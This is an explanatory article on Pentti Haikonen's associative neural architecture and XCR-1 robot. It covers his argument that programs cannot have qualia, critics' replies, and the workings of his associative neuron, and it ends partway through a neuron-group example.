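# Haikonen's associative neural architecture and the XCR-1 robot

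## Who Haikonen is and the ideas his work starts from

Pentti O. A. Haikonen is a Finnish electronics engineer who works on machine consciousness, a field whose researchers try to build machines with awareness, emotion, imagination and similar traits. He holds that no computer program can be conscious, however well it imitates a person, because conscious experience needs signals that carry their meaning directly and programs work only with symbols. He proposes using electronic circuits that learn by association instead. He has designed a whole artificial mind from such circuits, the Haikonen Cognitive Architecture (HCA), and has built a small three-wheeled robot, the XCR-1, which runs on a simplified version of the design and contains no microprocessor. He built the robot to test whether the circuits and the main principles of the architecture work, and he does not claim that it is conscious.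 But he thinks engineers could build a conscious robot along these lines with existing technology, if someone paid for it.

### Career and books

Haikonen earned a master's in electronics engineering in 1972, a licentiate (a Finnish research degree below the doctorate) in 1982, and a doctorate in 1999, all from Helsinki University of Technology. He began working on machine cognition in the 1990s. In the preface to *Robot Brains* (2007), he dates the first serious papers on machine consciousness to the start of the 1990s, when researchers such as Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton began proposing neural mechanisms for consciousness.

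*Towards associative non-algorithmic neural networks* (1994), a conference paper, describes the artificial neuron on which Haikonen's later work rests. The neuron learns to connect one signal with another, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to connect a bell with food. The patent *Associative Neuron in an Artificial Neural Network* (2000) goes back to a Finnish application of March 1997. Haikonen's doctoral thesis, *An Artificial Cognitive Neural System Based on a Novel Neuron Structure* (1999), was one of the first dissertations on machine consciousness. In it he joined associative neurons into a system of linked modules with inner imagery and inner speech, and ran parts of it as computer simulations. He intended the system to be "a creation in its own right" that engineers could adapt to practical uses, rather than a model of the human brain.

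By 2000 Haikonen was at Nokia Research Center, the Finnish telephone company's laboratory, where he presented the modular design in *A modular neural system for machine cognition* (2000). His title there was Principal Scientist for cognitive technology. In August 2008 he organised a two-day workshop on machine consciousness at the laboratory, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008) described in *Machine Consciousness (report from the Nokia Workshop)*. Goertzel had the impression that Nokia had put only modest resources into the conscious-robot programme, but he was pleased that a large company took the idea seriously. He reported that some participants thought practically any machine with a working loop of perception and action was already conscious, while others thought consciousness required some higher form of self-reflection. In 2009 Haikonen became an adjunct professor in the philosophy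 department at the University of Illinois at Springfield.

He has set out his views in three books:

- *The Cognitive Approach to Conscious Machines* (2003) gives the background philosophy, without mathematics.
- *Robot Brains* (2007) is the engineering volume, with circuit diagrams that run from the single neuron up to machine emotions and language.
- *Consciousness and Robot Sentience* (2012) concentrates on what consciousness is and how a robot might have it, and describes the XCR-1.

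World Scientific published a revised second edition of the last book, *Consciousness and Robot Sentience*, on 6 June 2019. Haikonen added a discussion of contemporary AI and its difficulty with meaning, and described abilities he had given the robot since the first edition.

### Qualia and the hard problem

Philosophers use *qualia* (singular *quale*) for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red, the taste of sugar or the pain of a burnt finger. Someone who has never seen colour can learn the wavelength of red light and which things reflect it, but will still not have the quale of red.

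In *Consciousness and the Quest for Sentient Robots* (2013), Haikonen approaches consciousness through eyesight. The lens of the eye projects an image onto the retina, where cells turn the light at each point into patterns of nerve signals. The brain receives only these patterns, yet people see a coloured world in front of them. Similarly, people feel pain in a finger, although the neural activity is in the brain. Haikonen calls this apparent placing of percepts in the world or in the body *externalization*, and he lists it with qualia as something a conscious machine would have to achieve.

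A neuroscientist who could trace every signal from the retina inward might explain in full how the brain sorts colours and guides a hand to a ripe tomato. That would account for everything a person can do with colour, but it would leave open why the brain activity looks like red from the inside, or why it looks like anything. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the *hard problem of consciousness* in a 1995 paper that Haikonen cites in *Robot Brains*. The related term *explanatory gap* refers to the missing step between a neural process and the experience that goes with it. For example, researchers can find out which brain activity accompanies pain without learning why that activity hurts.

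Haikonen accepts that the hard problem is real, and it shapes what he counts as success. He thinks that researchers miss the point when they describe consciousness as a kind of computation or propose to measure it by how thoroughly a system integrates its information, since engineers may well build robots that carry out many cognitive functions and imitate people successfully without there being "somebody inside". He defines consciousness as reportable perception that comes in the form of qualia. A percept is reportable if it has effects elsewhere in the system, such as leaving a memory, turning the head or prompting an "Ouch". The definition does not require intelligence, and Haikonen supposes that even the simplest animals are probably conscious in the same way as people, though with far less in their experience.

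The most important feature of qualia for Haikonen's engineering is their directness. A person who feels pain or sees red doesn't need the experience explained. Haikonen infers that the signals behind qualia must also work without interpretation, and his case against conscious programs starts from this inference.

### Symbols, meaning and grounding

Words and numbers lack this directness. Reading the word "pain" does not hurt, and the word means nothing to someone who knows no English. The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how a symbol comes to mean anything to the system that uses it. Imagine a visitor to Helsinki who knows no Finnish and has only a Finnish dictionary written for Finns. She looks up *pallo* and finds *pyöreä esine*, then looks up *pyöreä* and finds more Finnish. After years of this, she might be very good at predicting which words appear near each other and still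 not know that *pallo* means "ball". It would help if somebody held up a ball and said the word.

In *Consciousness and Robot Sentience*, Haikonen (2019) says computers are in the same position as the visitor. He argues that a symbol has no meaning in itself, so the meaning has to come into the system from outside. It can't come in as more symbols, because those would need interpreting too. The chain of interpretation has to end in something that is not a symbol, and for Haikonen it ends in the senses. He uses *ground* to mean giving a signal or a word its meaning through a causal or learned link to something sensed.

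Haikonen and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad both link the problem of grounding, which concerns meaning, to the problem of qualia, which concerns feeling. Harnad's *There is Only One Mind/Body Problem* (2008) describes how philosophers came to separate the two by imagining two robots, each indistinguishable from a person in every objective respect. The first has no experiences, and the second has "thoughts" that are not about anything. Harnad wants to reunite the problems by grounding symbols in the capacity to sort sensory input into categories. Haikonen instead links them through what he calls self-explanatory information, and the second edition of his *Consciousness and Robot Sentience* has a chapter titled "Self-Explanatory Information and Qualia". The idea is that sensory information that explains itself would stop the regress of symbols, and that in humans qualia are this kind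 of information. If he is right, AI's difficulty with meaning can't be solved satisfactorily until somebody understands qualia.

Two terms that Haikonen uses throughout his work follow from this. A signal is *sub-symbolic* when it stands for the feature that causes it, as the signal from a detector of red light stands for red. It is *symbolic* when it stands for something else by learned association. The same signal can be both. When a child hears the word "ball", the signals from the ear stand sub-symbolically for certain sound frequencies in a certain order. Once the child has heard the word often enough in the presence of balls, the same signals also stand for the toy, though the sound doesn't resemble it. *Haikonen's comment on article by Doan*, his reply to an article on his architecture, calls the symbolic use of signals a precondition for natural language and inner speech.

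A machine that thinks in words therefore needs both symbolic and sub-symbolic processing, but Haikonen believes the usual technologies each supply only one. Digital computers run programs over symbols but cannot handle sub-symbolic representations directly, while traditional neural networks work sub-symbolically but cannot run programs. Some engineers have combined the two, but Haikonen finds the results clumsy and remarks that the brain is "definitely not a hybrid system". He instead proposes a single network of associative neurons, in which every signal first represents a sensed feature and may later, through learning, also serve as a symbol.

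### The yellow ball

*Pentti Haikonen's architecture for conscious machines*, the article by Trung Doan to which Haikonen was replying, gives an example of how such signals would look inside a machine. Cameras point at a yellow ball and send the pattern of pixels to a preprocessor, a set of circuits that each detect one elementary feature. The preprocessor's output is an array of, say, 10,000 wires. The wires for roundness and yellow are on, while those for squareness, red and blue are off and carry no voltage. Other groups of wires represent size, brightness and edges. The combined pattern of on and off wires is the machine's representation of the ball. Haikonen calls this *distributed signal representation*.

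The machine stores neither a picture of the ball, since nothing in the array is itself round or yellow, nor a list of measurements. Doan makes the second point by comparing the machine with a computer that inspects balls on a production line. That computer also has a camera, but it turns the image into numbers. It might store a diameter of 70 and a colour code of 3, check them against the specification, and use if-then rules to decide whether the ball passes. This works well for inspecting balls, but the number 70 could just as well be a temperature or a price. It counts as a diameter only because a programmer wrote instructions that treat it as one.

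The wire for yellow stands for yellow without any such convention, because a circuit that responds to yellow light drives it. If an engineer moved the wire to the roundness circuit, it would stand for roundness. Haikonen confirmed this reading in his reply, saying that his neural machinery does not operate with numeric values and that the basic meaning of each signal is the elementary feature it represents. The publisher's biography for *Robot Brains* also quotes him as saying, "We do not think by numbers."

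The scheme also needs relatively few wires. If a machine has ten wires for colours, ten for shapes and ten for sizes, and one wire in each group is on at a time, its thirty wires can distinguish 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 kinds of object. A scheme with a separate wire for each kind would need a thousand. If any combination of wires may be on, *n* wires allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns. Doan gives 2<sup>1,000</sup> for a thousand wires, but adds that the usable number is far smaller because patterns stored in the same circuits can interfere with one another.

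A representation made of parts can also change part by part. If the yellow wire goes off and the blue one comes on while the rest of the pattern stays the same, the array now represents a blue ball, which the machine may never have seen. This is how Doan explains imagination in the Haikonen machine. The parts also help the machine learn words. Someone shows it several balls of different sizes and colours, one at a time, and says "ball" each time. The colour and size wires vary, but the wire for roundness is on every time, so the machine comes to link the sound with roundness. An orange would then presumably call up the word too, without further teaching.

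### Argument, simulation and hardware

The 10,000-wire machine in Doan's example is hypothetical. Haikonen's work as a whole combines things he has built with things he has argued for, and his account of consciousness is entirely argument. He developed it in his books from 2003 to 2019 and in papers between them. It includes the claims that qualia require direct signals, that programs cannot have qualia, and that suitable hardware could. He words the last claim carefully in his reply to Doan, writing that his architecture meets the "assumed prerequisites" for qualia when it is realized in hardware. He is firmer about software versions, writing "I am sure" that they will lack qualia, though they may be useful and educative.

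Haikonen's practical work began with computer simulations for his 1999 thesis, which tested his neuron and cognitive system with vision and language as the two modalities. In 2008 he and three co-authors tried his associative networks on ordinary engineering problems that have no bearing on whether a machine feels anything. They reported improvements in every technology they examined, including speech recognition, recognizing emotion in a voice, and analyzing electrical signals from muscles (Lesser, Schaeps and colleagues, 2008, *Associative neural networks for machine consciousness*).

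Doan credits Haikonen with developing microchips as a first step towards a full machine. *An associative neuron group microchip* (2002) and *An Associative Neuron Group Microchip with analog EEPROM weight matrix* (2006), both listed in the catalogue of VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, document such circuits. The second chip stores the strengths of its learned connections in analog memory. The chips did not become commercially available, and Haikonen built the neurons of the XCR-1 from general-purpose electronic components, which limits how many the robot can carry. He first described the robot in print in 2010 and has extended it since. The complete architecture, with all its senses and memories at full scale, has not been built.

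## The argument that a programmed computer cannot be conscious

In *Consciousness and the Quest for Sentient Robots*, Haikonen concludes that "there are no algorithms that could create consciousness". His reasons come at several points in the paper. Put in order, they are:

1. Consciousness is reportable perception in the form of qualia.
2. Qualia need no interpretation.
3. Symbols do need interpretation. A symbol describes a quality, while a quale is the quality as someone experiences it.
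4. So symbols cannot produce qualia.
5. Programs work only on symbols.
6. So no program can produce qualia, and no programmed machine can be conscious.

Haikonen denies only that symbols could make a being conscious. A conscious being can still think in symbols, as people do when they read or calculate.

The step to claim 4 also requires the assumption that the signals behind a quale must be as direct as the quale itself. Haikonen states this openly, writing that the transmission of these signals must be "direct and transparent", so that the information has its effect while the machinery that carries it stays hidden. His reason is that the brain has no sensors for its own neurons. Their firing therefore cannot appear as firing and can only have effects, which in the sensory circuits correspond to qualities of the thing perceived.

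Haikonen illustrates the difference with pain. A programmer could represent pain in a computer as a number in a file, with a higher number for worse pain, and Haikonen thinks it obvious that the computer would feel nothing. If the programmer forgot to write an instruction that reads the file, the number could stay at its maximum for a year while the computer kept working. In Haikonen's design, damage detectors trigger a system-wide reaction that tends to interrupt everything the machine is doing, so that some other activity can take over and perhaps end the damage. Haikonen told Doan that, apart from some hardwired reactions, no rules specify what the pain should do, though anyone simulating the machine on a computer would have to write rules.

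This comparison is a little unfair, because the number has no effects while the circuit affects the whole system. A programmer could write an interrupt that suspends every running task when the number passes some limit, which would give the program a system-wide reaction too. So the example shows only that a label for pain is not pain. Few people would dispute that, and functionalists certainly wouldn't. These philosophers hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role in a system, regardless of the system's material. The case that interests them is a program with a state that plays the same causal role as pain.

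### Self-explanatory information

Haikonen (2020) reaches a similar position from the symbol grounding problem in an article for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*. He suggests that self-explanatory information could give symbols their meaning, and that in humans this information is qualia. Because he equates having reportable qualia with being conscious, he hypothesizes that solving the grounding problem in a machine would also make the machine conscious.

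A reader of a web page about *Consciousness and Robot Sentience* asked to whom "self-explanatory" information was being explained, and whether it explained itself to itself. Haikonen replied that nobody explains it to anyone, because it requires no explanation. He wrote that colours, sounds, smells and pain "are their own meanings", and that people can associate further meanings with them. For example, people may come to associate the smell of smoke with danger, but they don't need to learn anything to experience the smell.

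An engineer could understand "self-explanatory" in two ways. If information is self-explanatory because someone experiences it directly, then it is qualia more or less by definition, and the engineer cannot tell whether a circuit contains any. If it is self-explanatory because the feature it represents causes it, then the engineer can easily build a circuit that uses it, but a mercury thermometer uses it too, since the temperature causes the height of the mercury that represents it. Haikonen needs the causal sense to claim that his circuits use self-explanatory information, and the experiential sense to claim that self-explanatory information is qualia.

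The human case doesn't establish that all self-explanatory information is qualia. Human blood carries oxygen in haemoglobin, which contains iron, but crab blood uses a copper compound instead. Similarly, a machine might have information that serves the same function as qualia without having qualia. Haikonen seems aware of this, since he concludes only that machines using self-explanatory information would be conscious *if* such information in general equals qualia. The description of his book's second edition also leaves open whether a machine that had solved the grounding problem in this way, but had no qualia, would be a zombie, the philosophers' term for something that behaves like a conscious being but experiences nothing.

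The 2020 article also rules out more machines than the earlier one. Haikonen had previously complained that traditional neural networks could not handle symbols. He now says that traditional multilayer networks, like digital computers, cannot use self-explanatory information. A multilayer network passes signals from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the output is right. Training also determines which mixture of inputs each hidden unit responds to, so the unit's signal has no assigned meaning. Most of these networks also run as programs on digital processors, which would disqualify them under the original argument.

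But a hidden unit's signal may still have a definite cause in the world. Researchers have found units in trained image networks that respond to curves, and others that respond to particular colours or textures. Finding out what such a unit responds to takes some work, as it does for a neuroscientist studying a cell in the visual cortex, but the network functions whether or not anyone finds out. Haikonen defines a sub-symbolic signal as one that stands for the feature that causes it, and the signal from a curve unit fits that definition. His objection is stronger against a network that receives only text, because its inputs are already words.

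### From direct experience to direct signals

The claim that qualia need no interpretation comes from introspection. It describes how red seems to the person who sees it, but Haikonen uses it to draw a conclusion about the signals in that person's head. How an experience seems can differ from how the brain processes the signals. For example, a sheet of paper looks white both at noon and under a yellowish lamp, although the light that reaches the eye is quite different. The visual system corrects for the lamp by comparing the paper with its surroundings, without the person noticing.

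Haikonen could accept all of that and say that the final signal is direct, no matter how much processing comes before it. But his point about transparency counts against this reply. If the machinery stays hidden from the person, introspection can't reveal what sort of machinery it is. A coded signal would seem just as direct as an uncoded one if the decoding stayed hidden too. For example, a fluent reader who glances at the word "fire" can't help taking in the meaning, and has no sense of decoding four letters.

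Haikonen also argues by elimination. He says that neural activity has effects but cannot appear as neural firings, so "the only possibility" is for sensory signals to appear as qualities of the outside world. This leaves out the possibility that they don't appear at all. When someone walks into sunlight, signals from the retina make the pupils narrow. Those signals are sensory and as direct as any in the body, but nobody feels the reflex as a quality of anything. Haikonen would presumably answer that the pupil reflex sends no report to the rest of the brain. That is reasonable, but it means that reporting explains the difference between the reflex and a conscious percept, so directness alone isn't sufficient for consciousness.

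Ron Chrisley's *Appearances can be deceiving* (2014) is a critical notice of the first edition of Haikonen's *Consciousness and Robot Sentience*. According to Chrisley, Haikonen thinks the crucial question is how the inner workings of a brain or an artificial system can appear as subjective experience and not as inner workings. Chrisley argues that Haikonen's account fails to answer this question, and that it is the wrong question anyway. He says that making the required changes to the question reveals an important gap in Haikonen's explanation of consciousness. Haikonen responded to his reviewers in the same journal issue.

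The word "appear" causes a difficulty. If neural activity appears as red, it must appear to someone, and that someone is a large part of what a theory of consciousness should explain. Haikonen tries to avoid the problem by saying that the perceiving self and the qualia arise together. On his account, the impression of being a self comes from awareness of one's own thoughts and from perceptions of one's own body, which is always present while the surroundings change. He therefore doesn't need a separate inner observer, but his account still doesn't explain why a circuit that monitors a body should give rise to an impression of anything.

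Chrisley had earlier worked with the philosopher Aaron Sloman on an account that places qualia in software. *The meta-problem and the transfer of knowledge between theories of consciousness* (2019) summarizes their position, virtual machine functionalism. A virtual machine here is a layer of processes that run on the hardware and have causes and effects of their own. One such process might observe others inside the same system and develop its own concepts for sorting what it finds. If it had no causal link to the system's motors, the system could never fully report those observations. *The meta-problem* reads Sloman and Chrisley as implying that this partial ineffability is a kind of elementary qualia. Haikonen defines consciousness as reportable, so he would have to reject the unreportable part of this account as well as its reliance on software.

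### What "non-numeric" means

Haikonen says his machinery does not operate with numeric values, and he counts numbers among the symbols that need interpretation. By "numeric" he could mean a coded description. A computer that measures a ball as 63 millimetres across can store the result in seven binary digits as 0111111. If the ball grows by a millimetre, the stored number becomes 1000000, with every digit changed. No single wire carries a stronger signal as the ball gets bigger, and a person or circuit must apply the right place values to get the size from the pattern.

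Haikonen must mean coded descriptions if he wants his own machine to pass. If he meant any signal whose amount matters, that would include a voltage that rises with the brightness of a lamp, but it would also include his own circuits, since his neurons add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. All analog circuits work on quantities in this way.

But programmers don't have to use such codes. A programmer could assign one bit of memory to yellow, another to round and so on, and have a camera switch the bits on and off. The memory would then hold the same pattern as the wires in Doan's example of the yellow ball, with no place values involved. If the yellow bit is still a symbol, that must be because of how it affects later processing, which in a computer happens through instructions, rather than because of its format.

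The computer scientist William Rapaport denies that symbols need a meaning from outside. *Semantics as Syntax* (Rapaport, 2017) restates his view, held since 1988, that meaning reduces to relations among symbols and that a computer could understand language by manipulating symbols alone. A brain, too, has only its own signals to work with. When a child connects the sound "ball" with the sight of a ball, two patterns of neural activity become linked, both inside the head. Haikonen can reply that the ball itself causes one of the patterns. This seems right to many people, and it is why no one learns Finnish from a dictionary alone. But a ball in front of a camera also causes a pattern in a computer's memory, so the reply applies to robots that run on programs as much as to Haikonen's.

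### A program that copies every signal

Suppose an engineer simulates a Haikonen machine wire by wire. A camera supplies the input, the computer updates the value of every wire many times a second, and the results drive the same motors. In the original machine, the voltage on the yellow wire acts directly on the next circuit. In the simulation, a memory cell holds the value for yellow, which affects nothing until the processor fetches it, carries out an instruction and stores the result elsewhere.

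Haikonen writes that computer programs cannot fully produce his architecture's combination of sub-symbolic and symbolic processing, and that with a microprocessor the robot would also lose its parallel operation, in which all the circuits work at the same time. The loss of parallel operation is real but doesn't look fundamental, since engineers can run many processors side by side. As for the combined processing, the simulation does have a causal chain from the ball to the motors. Yellow light caused the electrical charge in a physical memory cell, and a different charge would have made the motors do something else. The chain is longer and passes through the processor repeatedly, but Haikonen doesn't explain why length should matter to qualia.

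The intuition behind Haikonen's view is that a simulated mind might not be a mind, just as a simulated thunderstorm never makes the ground wet, however much computing power goes into it. A commenter made this comparison in an online discussion of William Lycan's *Qualitative Experience in Machines*. Functionalists usually reply that it depends on what is simulated, since a simulated pocket calculator really does add. So people who disagree about conscious programs disagree about whether pain is more like rain or more like addition. Pointing out that programs work on symbols doesn't help settle this, because the calculator works on symbols too.

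An argument about what it is to run a program might help Haikonen more. The philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed that everything implements every finite state automaton, an abstract machine that steps from one state to the next according to a table. A stone warming in the sun goes through a series of states, which could be paired with the steps of any program. If running the right program were enough for pain, the stone would be in pain. On this view, a computation exists only for someone who interprets the hardware as performing it, which is close to what Haikonen says about symbols, whereas a voltage turns a motor no matter how anyone describes it. The standard objection is that the pairing covers only one run of the program. A computer would have gone through different steps if it had received a different input, but nothing guarantees that the stone's states would have changed to match.

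Haikonen's argument is hard to apply to some machines. Engineers can turn many programs into fixed logic circuits, with no processor and no stored instructions. Such a circuit still uses binary codes, but they act on each other as directly as the voltages in the XCR-1. If Haikonen objects to codes, the circuit can't be conscious, but if he objects to instructions, perhaps it can. His published argument doesn't separate the two, which is understandable because they come together in ordinary computers.

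### Harry, Henrietta and Homer Simpson

Lycan's essay, which the National Humanities Center put up for discussion in 2009, defends what he calls the goose-gander thesis, that every problem for qualia in machines is equally a problem for qualia in humans. He imagines Harry, an android who behaves exactly like a talented American adult and whose internal flow of information parallels a person's. People normally judge from others' behavior that they have feelings. Lycan thinks they would do the same with aliens on a videotape, without knowing anything about alien biology. Harry's behavior is the same evidence, so anyone who denies that he has feelings has to give a reason to discount it.

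Lycan argues that Harry's origin in a workshop is no reason to deny that Harry has feelings. If scientists assembled a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being from synthetic cells, hardly anyone would deny the copy feelings because of its origin. Lycan also can't see why metabolism, which Harry lacks, should decide whether something has experiences.

Lycan's other example is Henrietta, who has a virus that is attacking her nervous system. Surgeons replace a few of her neurons with electronic devices that do the same job, then a few more, until none of the original tissue remains. Her personality, her senses and her descriptions of her inner life don't change. Someone who thinks machines can't have qualia must say that she lost hers during the operations, and Lycan doubts anyone could say when.

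In the discussion, Haikonen objected that Homer Simpson also talks like a human and displays pain but has no mental states, because he doesn't exist, and that Harry doesn't exist either. Lycan and several participants thought this missed the point. Lycan's opponents claim that a non-biological system *could not* have qualia, however similar it was to a human being, and one coherent imaginary case is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Haikonen's objection that the essay gives engineers no practical help is stronger.

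Haikonen hardly needed to attack Harry. Lycan's definition of a machine explicitly includes ones without a conventional computer architecture, or even a digital one, so Harry could run on Haikonen's circuits. Haikonen agrees with Lycan that an artifact could have qualia, and they disagree about Harry only if he runs on a program.

In the same discussion, the philosopher William Robinson gave a reply that would suit Haikonen much better. He pointed out that researchers look for the causes of experience in the activity of groups of neurons, and that Lycan hadn't said whether Harry's parts go through the same activity. In his view, Henrietta still has her qualia if her new parts go through that activity, but if they merely produce the same behaviour by other means, she is a zombie whatever she says. He also thought people have better evidence about each other than behaviour, since they know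 that others are built like them. Lycan conceded that similar construction would strengthen the case for feelings and agreed that Henrietta's example "does not settle anything".

Haikonen can use Robinson's answer by saying that the activity that matters is the passing of direct signals. Replacing Henrietta's neurons with electronic ones would then not threaten her consciousness. A variation on her story is harder for him to answer. In this version, each replacement is a microprocessor that calculates what the old neuron would have sent. Pulses still travel between the processors on separate lines, and only the inside of each processor runs on a program. The surgeons then begin merging neighbouring processors, two into one, until a single computer does the work of her whole brain and the old pulses exist only as entries in its memory. Henrietta reports no change at any stage.

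By Haikonen's argument, Henrietta has no qualia at the end. He could say that she lost them as the pulses between the devices turned into memory entries, which is a more definite answer than Lycan expected from his opponents. But the merging is gradual, so at some stage half the pulses would be gone. Chalmers discusses such cases in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). If Henrietta's experience of red had faded to a dull pink by then, she would still sincerely call it bright red, and she would be wrong about her own experience without any fault in her reasoning. Chalmers finds this implausible, though not contradictory. It is particularly awkward for Haikonen because he defines consciousness by what a system can report, and Henrietta's reports would be the same with or without qualia.

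### What else a conscious machine would need

A bimetal strip in a thermostat bends when the room warms up and switches off the heating. It responds directly to temperature, and no code or program comes between the two. If directness were sufficient for qualia, the thermostat would have them. Haikonen doesn't hold this, and his paper lists four requirements for a conscious machine:

- perception with qualia, with the percepts placed in the outside world or the body
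- awareness of its own mental content
- modules that report to one another
- a concept of self grounded in sensations from its body.

An engineer can work on the last three items on the list. The first contains qualia themselves, so the list doesn't show how to produce them, and directness has to take the first item's place. Directness may be necessary for qualia, but the argument gives little reason to think that adding it to the other three would be enough.

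In *From S3Q Theory to Implementation*, Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues (2026) propose that a system must meet three conditions to have qualia: it must sense and act in a real environment, simulate the world internally, and make predictions that cohere with what it observes. Haikonen would agree with much of this, since his own architecture also relies on a sensing body and on comparing input with expectations. But Grinberg and colleagues intend to meet the conditions by combining other researchers' published computational methods. For them, grounding in a real environment is only one of the three conditions, and it doesn't exclude computers.

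In *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert speculates that a system must keep forming symbolic abstractions from sensory fields, each with a geometry specific to its sense, to be aware of qualia. Like Haikonen, he thinks engineers could build machines that interact with people at a human level but have no subjective experience. He also thinks it quite plausible that they could build conscious ones. If Schubert is right, a machine with direct signals and no symbols would lack something that qualia require. Haikonen claims nearly the reverse, that symbols can't contribute to qualia.

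### Anil Seth and the appeal to life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also denies that computation is sufficient for consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely if AI continues along its current path, but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

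Seth and Haikonen would therefore both reject the idea of a conscious program, but their reasons lead to different machines. Haikonen would replace the processor with circuits that carry direct signals. These might make the machine more brain-like in Seth's sense, but they wouldn't make it alive. Although the XCR-1 can detect a blow to its body, it doesn't have to eat, repair itself or do anything else to stay in existence. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical essay on the article, notes that Seth remains open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive".

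Douglas Long, another philosopher in the discussion of Lycan's essay, suggested one way that life might matter. Food attracts a living creature and injury threatens it because of what the creature is, so its behaviour expresses concerns of its own. A robot on Mars searches for rocks that interest geologists but not the robot itself. Lycan was unconvinced by Long's position but admitted that he had no compelling argument against it.

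Haikonen argues against tying consciousness to biology by pointing out that all of the brain's activity is biological but most of it is unconscious. He concludes that biology can't be sufficient for experience and may not even be necessary. The first conclusion is sound, but it doesn't support the second, because something can be necessary without being sufficient, as petrol is for a petrol engine. Seth can agree that much living tissue feels nothing and still hold that only living things feel. To answer Seth, Haikonen would need a conscious machine that wasn't alive and some way of knowing that it was conscious.

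Nobody has built a conscious computer so far, and researchers disagree about whether anyone soon will. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that experts do not know. He says the most advanced AI systems might be as richly conscious as ordinary people within five to thirty years, or their resemblance to people might be empty mimicry, because experience might require something like intricate biological processes that no silicon chip could replicate.

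## The associative neuron and the neuron group

Haikonen builds his whole design from one circuit, the *associative neuron*. It has one input called the *main signal* and many others called *associative signals*. The neuron passes the main signal on to its output, and it can learn to produce the same output when only the associative signals are on. Suppose the main signal comes from a detector for the spoken word "ball" and the associative signals come from a camera's feature detectors. After some training, the sight of a ball will evoke the signal for the word.

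### How one neuron learns

Haikonen's patent application *Artificial associative neuron synapse* (2004) describes the circuit in detail. Each associative signal enters through its own *synapse*, a small circuit that stores a weight of 0 or 1, initially 0. The synapse multiplies the main signal by its associative signal. Both signals are either 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only when both are on. Once this has happened often enough, the weight switches to 1 and stays there.

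The neuron multiplies each associative signal *a* by the weight *w* of its synapse and adds up the results. The total is the *evocation sum*:

*E* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub>

It then adds the main signal *s* to *E*, and its output is on if the sum is greater than a threshold *T*.

In the older patent, *Associative Neuron in an Artificial Neural Network*, the neuron compares only *E* with the threshold in the last step, and the output is on if *E* passes or *s* is on. This makes it easier to require several associative signals at once. In the additive version, a threshold high enough to stop a single associative signal would also stop a main signal of the same strength.

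The number of coincidences needed depends on the application. According to the older patent, one example may be enough, while the 2004 circuit needs several. *Robot Brains* calls the first kind instant Hebbian learning and the second correlative Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other.

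The 2004 circuit records coincidences in a shift register, a row of one-bit memory cells. Each time the associative signal comes on, the register stores a 1 if the main signal is on too and a 0 if it isn't, and the older entries move along by one cell. In one version the register has four cells, and the weight switches on when all four contain a 1. Lowering a reference voltage relaxes this to three out of four. Another version has five cells and requires four 1s.

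Haikonen introduced the shift register because his earlier method was hard to put on a chip. That method charged a capacitor at each coincidence and let the charge leak away slowly through a resistor, so that the voltage gave a running average. But the practical limit for a capacitor on a chip is about one picofarad. Even with a resistor of a trillion ohms, which is also hard to make on a chip, the average would fade in about a second. The shift register changes only when a new signal arrives, so it keeps its contents between training signals for as long as the power stays on.

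The older patent also gives the neuron a control input that turns learning on and off, since it isn't useful to learn every situation. Another input blocks the output. Extra outputs indicate whether the main signal and the associative signals agree, which matters in the feedback loop.

### Other artificial neurons

Descriptions of artificial neurons usually start with the model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, as *Neural Network Models for Pattern Recognition and Associative Memory* (Carpenter, 1991) does. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Haikonen's neuron does the same with its associative signals. Giving one input of a McCulloch–Pitts neuron a fixed weight larger than the threshold would make it behave like Haikonen's, because that input could always turn the neuron on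 by itself.

The arithmetic is therefore not new, but the special input changes what the output stands for. The output of Haikonen's neuron stands for the same thing as its main signal, whatever else the neuron learns, whereas a McCulloch–Pitts neuron's output stands for whatever combination of inputs its weights pick out. Haikonen's doctoral thesis describes this as preserving the "point-of-origin meaning" of the signals. His older patent describes how the meaning of individual signals becomes blurred in large networks of conventional neurons, which makes the networks hard to design and manage.

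A closer precedent came from Helsinki University of Technology, where Haikonen studied. *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems* (Kohonen, Lehtiö and Oja, 1981) describes a network in which each unit adds a "forcing stimulus" to a weighted sum of its other inputs. During learning, the forcing stimulus, like Haikonen's main signal, has the value that the unit should later produce by itself. In the simplest network, the forcing stimulus is inactive during recall. In a second network, it also carries the ordinary sensory input, which is closer to Haikonen's arrangement.

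Most neural networks today learn by *backpropagation*. After the network produces an answer, a program measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect it. The program then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over many examples. A synapse in Haikonen's neuron learns from only the two signals that reach it, without this calculation, so it can learn from a single example and each synapse can be a separate circuit.

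Backpropagation can discover useful combinations of features. Suppose a teacher uses the made-up word "dax" for red balls and yellow boxes, and "wug" for yellow balls and red boxes. After lessons on all four objects, the "dax" and "wug" neurons both have links from red, yellow, round and square, so every object gives each word a sum of 2. A network with a hidden layer can learn the distinction by backpropagation. In Haikonen's kind of network, somebody would have to provide signals for combinations such as red-and-round, or give each of the four objects its own neuron and link those neurons to the words.

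### Teaching two words to a neuron group

A *neuron group* is a set of associative neurons that share their associative inputs. Each neuron has its own main signal, so a group can link one pattern of signals to another. The group in this example has four visual lines as its associative inputs (round, square, red and yellow) and two neurons, one for the word "ball" and one for "box". In a real machine each word would be a pattern on many lines, but one line per word is enough to show how the group works.

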